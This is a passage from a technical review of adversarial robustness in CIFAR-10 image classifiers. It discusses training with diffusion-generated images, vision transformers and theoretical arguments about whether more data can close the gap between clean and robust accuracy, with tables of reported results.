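In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied only the number of generated images. They trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512 and a ratio of 0.3. The table gives the highest clean accuracy during training, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best epoch and at the end of training.

| EDM images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
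|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears as the generated set grows. Without generated images, the network lost 9 points of robust accuracy between its best epoch and its last. With 500,000 or more, it lost none, so early stopping no longer matters much.

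Clean accuracy rose by 6.6 points with the first million generated images and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity. The rows for one and five million images support this explanation, since 400 epochs were enough to show the network all of those images. The last row is weaker evidence because the network trains on only 14 million generated images in 400 epochs, so it can have seen at most 28% of the 50 million.

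Accuracy plateaued at a higher level with longer training. With 20 million generated images and a batch size of 2,048, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final clean accuracy from 91.45% to 92.54% and robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Large generated sets therefore help partly because they allow much longer training without overfitting.

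### Image quality and correct labels

Wang and colleagues tested how much image quality matters by running the EDM generator with fewer steps, which produces worse images, and training a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each version.

| Sampling steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
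| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |

Even the poor images generated in five steps raised clean accuracy by 4.4 points and robust accuracy by 3.4 points compared with using no extra images. Beyond 20 steps, image quality and both accuracies stopped improving.

They then repeated the test with an EDM generator that cannot be told which class to generate, and labeled its images with a standard classifier that is 96.15% accurate. With 20 sampling steps, the FID was 1.96 and the network reached 89.76% clean and 62.45% robust accuracy, which are 1.4 and 0.9 points lower than with the class-conditional generator.

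Worse labels are a more likely cause of the loss of clean accuracy than the small difference in FID. The class-conditional images from ten steps had a worse FID of 2.48, yet the network trained on them was 1.2 points more accurate on clean images. If labels are the cause, part of EDM's advantage over the earlier DDPM results comes from dropping the pseudo-labels.

Data augmentation had helped without extra data, but it did not help when Wang and colleagues trained with a million EDM images. They tried CutMix, Cutout and three other schemes, and none beat ordinary cropping and flipping on robust accuracy.

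### The penalty weight with generated images

In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, raising the TRADES penalty weight β increased robustness but sharply reduced clean accuracy. With a million EDM images, by contrast, raising β from 2 to 5 lowered WRN-28-10's clean accuracy only from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised its robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Raising β to 8 lowered clean accuracy further, to 90.25%, without improving robustness.

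The rest of the training method also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 trained with 10 million generated images at 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. The WRN-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained with 20 million images has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. The first network has the smaller accuracy gap because its clean accuracy is higher, but its robust accuracy is 3.4 points lower.

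### Vision transformers

Until recently, nearly all the best CIFAR-10 results came from wide residual networks, which pass small filters over the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Transformers usually need more data, and they had been less robust on small datasets.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained transformers on the 50 million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. They kept most of the earlier procedure but replaced the usual optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, with Lion. Their ViT-B/2 has 85 million parameters, about a third as many as WRN-70-16. After 2,000 epochs it reached 94.35% clean and 71.31% robust accuracy, 1.1 and 0.6 points higher than WRN-70-16 trained on the same images for the same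 number of epochs.

Lion did not cause the difference between the two architectures. A WRN-28-10 trained with Lion did almost as well as one trained with gradient descent, with 92.47% clean and 67.42% robust accuracy. The transformer needed Lion, though, and reached only 75.06% clean accuracy with gradient descent.

The transformer, ViT-B/2, depended almost entirely on generated images. Wu and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of images and measured its robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack.

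| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Removing all the original images lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points and did not lower clean accuracy. They still mattered indirectly, because the generator was trained on them.

For this network, changing the penalty weight β hardly traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. Lowering β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 93.39% to 95.21% and robust accuracy from 70.98% to 71.22%. Wu and colleagues chose β = 3, which gave the highest robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Choosing β = 2 would have given almost a point more clean accuracy with nearly the same robust accuracy.

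Larger networks and longer training helped further. ViT-B/2 reached 94.92% clean and 72.52% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs. ViT-L/2, with 302 million parameters, reached 95.76% and 74.97% after 10,000 epochs, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the leading RobustBench entry. RobustBench had not listed the transformers by April 2026, so their robust accuracies come from the paper's own AutoAttack runs.

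ViT-L/2 is also a percentage point more accurate on clean images than the standard WRN-28-10 on RobustBench. An adversarially trained network can therefore be more accurate on clean images than a standard one if it is eight times as large and trains on 50 million more images.

### Using the generator's internal features

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, by Huang, Chen and Lin (February 2026), adds a use for diffusion models besides sampling images. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to compute internal features that describe what the picture shows. Huang and colleagues train the classifier to have similar features.

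For each training image, they add a little noise and pass the result through the same frozen EDM generator that produced the extra images. They record the activations in the middle of its network and average them over the picture. A small extra network, called a projection head, translates the classifier's features for the attacked image into the same format. The training loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{TRADES}} - \lambda\,\cos\big(\text{projected classifier features},\ \text{diffusion features}\big)$$

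where the cosine measures how similar the two lists of numbers are and λ is 1.2. The classifier thus learns to describe an attacked image much as the generator describes the unattacked one. The method adds about 4% to training time, and the generator plays no part once the classifier is trained.

Huang and colleagues compared networks with and without this term at the same number of epochs.

| Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy, without and with alignment | Robust accuracy, without and with alignment |
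|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

Both accuracies rose in every row, and clean accuracy rose more. Without generated images, clean accuracy rose 4.6 points, even though the classifier and the generator had seen only the 50,000 originals. This brought it to within about half a point of Carmon and colleagues' network with 500,000 real images. With a million or more generated images, alignment added only about one point, so the benefits of alignment and generated images seem to partly overlap.

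The benefit of alignment came from the generator's training, not just from the noise. Huang and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the generator's encoder to classify noisy images, then used its features as the alignment target. Robust accuracy was 62.62%, compared with 63.35% without alignment. Features from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general image generator, helped, but less than those from the generator trained on CIFAR-10.

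The generator's encoder, adversarially trained as a classifier, reached 87.77% clean and 55.76% robust accuracy, both lower than the aligned WRN-34-10 without generated images.

Other recent work tries to get more from a small number of generated images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports 89.85% clean accuracy on WRN-28-10 with a new training loss and 50,000 generated images, 3.12 points above a competing method that used the same images. Wang and colleagues had earlier reached 86.15% with the same number of generated images and needed more than 200,000 to pass 89.85%.

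## The view that more data cannot close the gap

Adversarially trained networks come within a few points of the clean accuracy of standard networks when they are trained with 50 million generated images, but several theoretical results suggest that more data may not close the remaining gap. In some of these results, accuracy depends on patterns that an attacker can reverse, so no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In others, such a classifier exists but is too complex for the models that researchers train. A third group shows that extra data can widen the gap before narrowing it.

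### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known example of the first kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature is strong, because it equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each is Gaussian noise with variance 1 whose mean is shifted slightly toward the label:

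$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Suppose p is 0.95. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is then right 95% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so if η = 3/√d, it has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time. For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, η is only about 0.054, so a single weak feature is almost pure noise.

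An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature so that its mean becomes −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as they would for the opposite label, and the averaging classifier is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature remains useful because its values are ±1 and the attacker can change it by only about 0.11, which is too little to flip its sign.

Theorem 2.1 extends this to every possible classifier. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

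$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, the fraction p/(1 − p) is 19, which gives these limits:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.5% | 9.5% |

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature is +1 while the weak features are drawn around −η. Such inputs make up 5% of the −1 class in clean data, where the strong feature is wrong, and 95% of the +1 class under attack, where it is right. The two sets have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Answering +1 instead of −1 on all these inputs lowers clean accuracy on the −1 class by 5 points and raises robust accuracy on the +1 class by 95 points.

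The limit applies even to a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution, so no training set can lift it. Tsipras and colleagues also worked out what happens when a linear classifier with a standard loss (the soft-margin support vector machine) is trained on unlimited data from this model. Standard training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives p for both. With p = 0.95, adversarial training has a clean accuracy more than four points lower than standard training, however much data is used.

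The same pattern appeared in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave them none. Standard training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

Their measurements with neural networks are harder to interpret. The robust networks fell behind the standard ones only as the training set grew. This would happen under a permanent trade-off, but a temporary gap would begin the same way, and the gap that Raghunathan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 later narrowed.

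### Alternating bands on a line

Zhang and colleagues' example, a line divided into bands where the label switches every ε, has no weak features. The conflict is between a classifier that labels every band correctly, which an attacker can always fool, and one that gives the same label everywhere, which is wrong half the time.

TRADES favours the first of these two classifiers when its penalty weight β is close to zero, and the second when β is very large. More data would only locate the band edges more precisely, which does not help against an attacker who can cross a whole band.

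The trade-off depends on the width of the bands. Suppose they are wider than ε. The classifier with the correct label in every band then loses robust accuracy only within ε of each edge, a region 2ε wide. Giving a band the same label as its neighbours removes two edges and recovers the 4ε lost around them, but misclassifies the whole band. This increases robust accuracy only if the band is narrower than 4ε. With wider bands, the classifier that is perfect on clean points is also the most robust, so there is no trade-off.

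### Distances between classes in real datasets

In both examples, the attacker can move an input to a place where a different label is more likely, so the perturbations are not consistent. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues tested whether this can happen with real images. For every image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

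| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

Every distance between differently labeled images is more than 2ε, so an attacker cannot make two of them meet even by moving both. The smallest distance is more than three times 2ε on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 times 2ε on SVHN. The SVHN figure holds only after Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images, two of them duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy. They also removed a few duplicates and noisy images from Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes.

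They then proved that when images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest image.

1. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other.
2. An attacker who moves it by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class.
3. By the triangle inequality, it is still more than r from every other class, so the answer does not change.

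For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. If the separation holds for all images of these kinds, the models of Tsipras and Zhang do not describe CIFAR-10 at that budget. Yang and colleagues note that the Gaussian features in Tsipras's model have no maximum value, so its classes overlap.

The theorem requires separation across all possible images, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that even if close pairs of images from different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets. That is a reasonable defence here, because the accuracy gap is measured on benchmarks. They also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

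The larger problem is that the proof gives no way to find the classifier, because it uses the distance to every possible image of a class and a training set contains only some of them. Separation is also a poor measure of how hard the classes are to learn. If photographs that all lie far apart were labeled at random, the classes would be just as well separated, and a classifier that fitted them perfectly and robustly would exist. But no number of labeled photographs would help predict the label of a new one. Real classes are far more regular than random labels, and the amount of data needed to learn them depends on that regularity, which the distances do not measure.

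On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks reached 99.8% accuracy on clean training images and about 93% on attacked ones, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The networks could represent a classifier that was accurate and robust on the training images, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, reduced the difference between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 92.4% to 95.2%, compared with 96.7% for a standard network with dropout. The training data were the same, so some of the gap came from the training method. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a product of current methods. Their results support this more strongly for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, where dropout raised clean accuracy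 by less than two points and the networks stayed more than seven points behind standard ones.

### The argument from human vision

Raghunathan and colleagues reach the same conclusion from human vision, which is accurate on photographs and unaffected by perturbations too small to see. For the same reason, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) rejects the idea that robust classifiers do not exist.

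Human vision is strong evidence against the claim that robust classification of photographs is impossible, but it may not show that the whole accuracy gap can be closed. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Where that is so, human vision shows only that a robust classifier can be as accurate as a person. A standard network could be more accurate than people because it uses features an attacker can reverse, and a robust network would lose that advantage. The best standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, so human vision would show that the whole gap can be closed only if people were about that accurate on such small images.

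Human vision is also a different kind of system from a neural network, and people do not learn to see from 50,000 small labeled images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured one difference in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They adjusted random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. Repeating this many times gave them a sample of the images that the network confidently classifies as, say, a cat. For a standard WRN-28-10, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If a network's "cat" region extends in nearly every dimension of image space, every photograph of a dog lies close to it.

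Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust remained far from the figure for photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, since a person would recognize far more images as cats than the photographs, including cat photographs with faint noise added in any direction. Still, the result supports the view that current networks are far from the classifier that human vision shows is possible. It leaves open whether more data, a different architecture or a different training method would bring them closer.

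### Classifiers that are too simple to be robust

Nakkiran lists three reasons why training might miss a robust classifier that exists. Learning it might take too many examples or too much computation, or it might be more complex than any classifier in the family that the training method searches. If the last reason is correct, extra data cannot help, because the family does not contain the robust classifier.

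His first construction resembles the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues. Each of n coordinates equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the coordinates. A classifier that adds up all the coordinates has an error that shrinks exponentially as n grows, and random noise has little effect on it. But each coordinate moves the sum toward the correct label by only 0.02 on average, and an attacker with a budget of ½ can shift every coordinate by ½ in the opposite direction.

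The following figures are for an attacker with that budget.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Sum of 3 coordinates | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Sum of 10,001 coordinates | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 10,001 coordinates, each first rounded to ±1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Each extra coordinate makes the linear classifier a little more accurate and much easier to attack. Nakkiran proves that this trade-off holds for all classifiers that add up some subset of the coordinates:

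$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \;\ge\; 1$$

where γ is a positive constant that does not depend on n. If the clean error is close to zero, the robust error must be close to one. Rounding avoids the trade-off completely, as it does in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

In this example, the classes are separated, so the perturbations never change the correct answer, and a good robust classifier exists. A researcher who trained only linear models would still measure a large gap at every training-set size, and might wrongly conclude that accuracy and robustness are incompatible. Raghunathan and colleagues' proof that the gap vanishes with unlimited data does not apply here, because it assumes that the model can represent the best predictor.

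Rounding is a small addition, so one might suspect that robust classifiers are only ever slightly more complex than standard ones. Nakkiran's second construction rules this out. Let z be a string of n random bits and let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each string in a way that is very hard to compute, such as a completely random table. The label is g(z), and the input is

$$x = \big(\varepsilon\, g(z),\; z\big)$$

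A standard classifier can read the label from the first coordinate and never make a mistake. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of ε, after which a classifier must compute g from the remaining bits to find the label. Any classifier that runs in less than exponential time then does barely better than guessing. With unlimited time, a classifier could look up the answer and have no robust error.

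A random table is also impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples, since each example reveals only one entry. The table has about a billion entries when n = 30 and about 10³⁰ when n = 100. So in this construction a robust classifier exists, but no feasible amount of data would reveal it. Nakkiran cites a proof that, under reasonable assumptions, robust learning needs at most polynomially more examples than standard learning. A random table falls outside such assumptions because nothing limits what it can contain. He concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests a more realistic version in which g is merely too hard for networks of a given size.

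For photographs, the corresponding claim is that current networks are too small or have the wrong structure. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training needs larger networks than standard training does, and Wang and colleagues blamed limited capacity when their WRN-28-10 stopped improving at about 91% clean accuracy. Nakkiran's theorems show that this explanation is possible, but not that it is correct for any image dataset. Unlike the argument from overlapping classes, this explanation predicts that a large enough or better-designed network would close the gap given enough data.

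### When more data first widens the gap

Adding an example does not always shrink the gap, even if the right classifier exists and the model can represent it. Chen and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers with weights between −W and W, trained with the linear loss −y⟨w, x⟩. They studied the gap in clean test loss between the adversarially trained model and the standard one.

In the Gaussian model, coordinate j of an input has mean yμ(j) and standard deviation σ(j). Let u(j) be the average of y times that coordinate over the n training examples, which estimates μ(j). Standard training gives the coordinate the largest allowed weight, with the sign of u(j). Adversarial training adds a penalty of ε times the size of the weight, because the attacker can shift the coordinate by ε. The best weight is therefore zero unless |u(j)| is greater than ε.

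When all coordinates have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the attacker's budget determines which of two patterns occurs:

- If ε < μ, the gap widens while n is below max{3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ))} × (σ/μ)². Once n reaches (K₀ + 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ))) × (σ/μ)², the gap narrows with every further example and approaches zero. K₀ is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open.
- If ε > μ, the gap widens with every example and approaches a positive limit.

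One of the cases that Chen and colleagues plot has a single coordinate with μ = 1, σ = 2, W = 1 and ε = 0.5. A positive weight gives 69.1% clean accuracy, which is the best possible here, a negative weight gives 30.9%, and a zero weight amounts to guessing. Averaging over all possible training sets gives the following clean accuracies:

| Training examples | Standard | Adversarial | Gap in accuracy | Gap in linear loss |
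|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3% | 57.1% | 0.2 points | 0.011 |
| 4 | 63.1% | 62.0% | 1.1 points | 0.058 |
| 14 | 68.0% | 65.8% | 2.2 points | 0.116 |
| 36 | 69.1% | 67.9% | 1.2 points | 0.064 |
| 100 | 69.1% | 69.0% | 0.1 points | 0.006 |

Both models improve with every example. The gap widens at first because the standard model needs only the sign of u to be right, while the adversarially trained model also needs u to exceed 0.5. The theorem guarantees widening only up to six examples, but the gap peaks at 14. After that, the standard model has little room to improve, and the adversarially trained model catches up.

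The number of examples at which the gap peaks scales with (σ/μ)², so it grows quickly with the noise. At σ = 20, the gap would widen until about 1,400 examples. It would also widen for longer if ε were closer to μ. A researcher who measured the gap only before the peak could easily conclude that more data makes it worse.

With ε = 1.5, the attacker's budget exceeds the signal. As u settles near 1 with more examples, it almost always falls below the threshold, so adversarial training stops using the coordinate. Its clean accuracy falls from 55.7% with one example to 53.0% with 16 and 50.1% with 100, while the standard model's accuracy approaches 69.1%.

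These figures differ from those in Chen and colleagues' preprint because its proof contains an error. When |u| < ε, the proof gives the coordinate the largest weight with the wrong sign. The best weight is zero, because any nonzero weight loses more to the attacker than it gains. Correcting the error halves the gap and its limits but doesn't change the thresholds or the shape of the curve.

If the coordinates have different means, the gap that remains with unlimited data is W times the sum of the signals in all coordinates where μ(j) is below ε. These coordinates match Tsipras and colleagues' weak features, which are useful on clean inputs but too small to withstand the attack.

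The theorem for the Bernoulli model is similar. Each coordinate is +θ or −θ and agrees with the label with probability (1 + τ)/2, so its mean signal is θτ. The gap oscillates as examples are added, but its trend rises and then falls to zero if ε < θτ, and rises toward a positive limit if ε > θτ. With θ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the trend eventually falls to zero when τ = 0.5 and approaches a positive limit when τ = 0.1.

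For τ = 0.1, however, the attacker cannot change the sign of any coordinate. Rounding would remove the attack, as in Nakkiran's construction, so the permanent gap comes from using a linear classifier. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute permanent gaps to perturbations that change the true answer, but that explanation does not cover this case.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "provably unavoidable for existing adversarial training frameworks", but in their own theorems the gap vanishes whenever the attacker is weak enough.

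### When more data raises clean error

Min and colleagues' theorem about the adversarially trained model's own clean loss uses the same Gaussian model. An attacker is weak if ε is a small enough fraction of μ, intermediate if ε is slightly below μ, and strong if ε is at least μ. In the intermediate case, the stage in which more data raises the loss becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.

The proof relies on the formula from Chen and colleagues' preprint, and the error matters more here. With the correct weight of zero, the loss falls steadily for every ε below μ, so the middle case disappears, but the late rise for ε above μ remains.

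The same paper also reports simulations that do not depend on the formula. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that divides a line at one point and counted its mistakes directly. The two classes had means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1. For attack budgets up to 0.5, clean error fell with more data after the third example. For budgets between 0.7 and 1.0 it rose and then fell, and above 1 it kept rising. For a linear support vector machine in two dimensions, the change from falling to steadily rising loss came somewhere between budgets of 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.7, more data raised the loss even though the budget was smaller than the signal in each coordinate, which was 1.

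Min and colleagues also constructed the Manhattan model, an example in which the rise in clean error is easy to follow. It has N columns, each with a +1 point at height μ and a −1 point at height −μ. The classifier chooses a dividing height in each column and, when several heights fit the training data equally well, picks the one closest to zero.

1. In a column without training examples, the dividing height is zero, which is correct for both points.
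2. If the training set contains the +1 point, robust training lowers the dividing height to μ − ε, so that the attacker cannot push the point below it.
3. If ε is less than 2μ, this is still above the −1 point, and both points remain correctly classified.
4. If ε is more than 2μ, the dividing height drops below the −1 point, which the classifier now gets wrong.

For budgets below 2μ, clean error is therefore zero at every training-set size. Above 2μ (and up to ½), each column with training examples has one wrong point, and the expected clean error after n examples is

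$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}\right]$$

With ten columns, the error rises from 5% after one example to about 33% after ten and nearly 50% after fifty. More data hurts because the classifier's default is already perfect, and every example forces it to protect a point that the attacker can move past a point of the other class. The distances Yang and colleagues measured suggest that this does not happen on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because no two differently labeled images are within that distance of each other.

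The same distances do not determine which side of Chen and colleagues' threshold photographs fall on. That threshold compares the budget with the difference between the class averages in each coordinate. Two classes of photographs can have almost the same average image even though every pair of images is far apart. A budget of 8/255 could then allow a strong attack on a linear classifier that uses raw pixels. The theorems give no way to calculate a threshold for the features that a deep network computes from the pixels.

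## Whether the gap closes when both models get the same extra data

The adversarially trained networks with the highest clean accuracy used millions of extra images, but researchers usually compare them with standard networks trained without any.

Chen and colleagues' example with a single coordinate shows how misleading it can be to compare models trained on different amounts of data. An adversarially trained model with 14 examples has 65.8% clean accuracy and a standard model with four examples has 63.1%, so adversarial training seems not to reduce clean accuracy. When both models have 14 examples, the standard model's clean accuracy is 2.2 points higher.

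An adversarially trained model with extra data could therefore overtake a standard model trained on less data even if part of the trade-off were permanent, so this result is weak evidence that limited data fully explains the gap.

### Standard self-training on the 500,000 unlabeled images

Raghunathan and colleagues ran a control that most papers omit. They trained a standard WRN-28-10 without attacks on CIFAR-10 plus the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images from Tiny Images. This is standard self-training, which is robust self-training (RST) without its two robust loss terms. Clean accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.4%, but robust accuracy was only 0.3%, so the extra images alone did not make the model robust.

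The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points for the same architecture under three comparisons.

| Which network has the extra images | Gap with PGD training | Gap with TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.2 − 87.3 = 7.9 | 95.2 − 84.0 = 11.2 |
| Only the adversarially trained one | 95.2 − 91.8 = 3.4 | 95.2 − 89.7 = 5.5 |
| Both | 96.4 − 91.8 = 4.6 | 96.4 − 89.7 = 6.7 |

When both models got the same extra data, the gap fell by 3.3 points with PGD training and by 4.5 with TRADES, about two fifths in each case. Comparison with the older standard network gives a reduction of slightly more than half. The two comparisons differ by 1.2 points, or 120 of the 10,000 test images, which is about four times the sampling error.

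The gap also narrowed partly because the extra images reduced both networks' errors. The standard network's error fell by a quarter, from 4.8% to 3.6%. If the PGD-trained network's error had also fallen by a quarter, the gap would have shrunk from 7.9 to 5.9 points, but the PGD-trained network would still have made 2.6 times as many mistakes as the standard one. Its error actually fell by 35%, from 12.7% to 8.2%, which narrowed the gap by another 1.3 points, to 4.6. After the extra images, it made 2.3 times as many mistakes as the standard network.

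The 4.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 could be an underestimate, because pseudo-labels probably lower the standard network's accuracy more than the adversarially trained network's. On SVHN, replacing pseudo-labels with true labels raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points for the standard network and 0.4 points for the adversarially trained one. If true labels had the same effect on CIFAR-10, the gap would widen to about 5.3 points.

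The TRADES comparison is better controlled than the PGD one, where the two networks also weighted clean images differently. Carmon and colleagues' own network reached 84.5% clean accuracy with TRADES and no extra images. With that baseline, the gap falls from 10.7 to 6.7 points, a reduction of 37%.

### Small budgets, where RST overtakes standard training

The gap appears to reverse at small perturbation budgets. On the small WRN-40-2, RST reaches a clean accuracy of 95.58% at 1/255 and 95.15% at 2/255, compared with 94.63% for the standard network.

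The reversal also held at every smaller number of labels that Raghunathan and colleagues tried. With the fewest labels, RST's clean error was up to 20% lower, in relative terms, than the standard network's. RST's robust accuracy exceeded that of plain adversarial training by about 15 points with few labels and about 5 with many.

They gave the unlabeled images less weight when labels were scarce, because a standard network trained on fewer labels assigns worse pseudo-labels. With 5,000 labeled images, the pseudo-labeled images made up a tenth of the loss, compared with nine tenths with the whole training set. Even that weight was enough for RST to overtake the standard network.

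But the standard WRN-40-2 had none of the 500,000 extra images. If self-training improved its accuracy by 1.2 points, as it did for the larger network, it would reach about 95.8%. RST would then trail it by about 0.25 points at 1/255 and 0.7 points at 2/255. Plain adversarial training trails by 0.48 and 1.94 points when neither network has extra images, so the extra data would have closed about half of the gap at 1/255 and nearly two thirds at 2/255.

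The results for rotated and shifted images have the same weakness. RST reached 95.8% and the standard network 94.6%, so the standard network would match RST if self-training raised its accuracy by 1.2 points.

Theorem 2's guarantee for linear regression holds for any standard model that fits the labeled data exactly, so it does not determine which standard model to compare with. If a researcher found a better standard model and used it as the labeler, RST would be at least as accurate as that model too. This is not true of neural networks at 8/255, where RST's 91.8% accuracy is several points below that of every standard network. Better pseudo-labels alone are unlikely to make up that difference.

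### Generated images and the missing standard control

With 50 million generated images and the alignment method from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the transformer ViT-B/2 reaches 95.13% clean accuracy, higher than the 94.78% of the standard WRN-28-10 on RobustBench. But the standard network has fewer than half as many parameters and trained only on the original 50,000 images.

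A fair comparison needs a standard ViT-B/2 trained on the same 50 million images. In their main results, Gowal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare adversarially trained networks only with one another, so they include no such control for any architecture. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* reports that generated images raised clean accuracy by up to 7.5 points in adversarial training with the ℓ∞ budget. That gain narrows the gap between models trained on the same data by the full 7.5 points only if a standard network gains nothing from the generated images.

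Gowal and colleagues describe a widespread belief that samples from generative models are not varied enough to improve standard classifiers. That belief predates the better diffusion models of 2022 and later, so it is a weak reason to leave out the control, a standard model trained on the same generated data.

Even without the control, the like-for-like gap is at least as large as the gap to a standard network trained on the original images. Having the generated images available cannot make the best standard network worse, because whoever trains it can choose not to use them.

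For WRN-28-10, that baseline is 94.78% on RobustBench, 95.2% in Raghunathan and colleagues' paper, and 95.37% in Hou and Liu's *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026). Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained adversarially with 20 million generated images, has 92.44% clean accuracy, so the like-for-like gap is at least 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on the baseline.

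The next table uses 95.2% as the standard network's baseline accuracy and shows how the gap depends on the effect generated images would have on that accuracy. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 84.55% without generated images, a gap of 10.7 points.

| Assumed accuracy of the standard network with generated images | Gap | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 95.2% (no gain) | 2.8 points | 74% |
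| 96.4% (same gain as from Tiny Images) | 4.0 points | 63% |
| 98.8% (three quarters of its errors removed) | 6.4 points | 40% |

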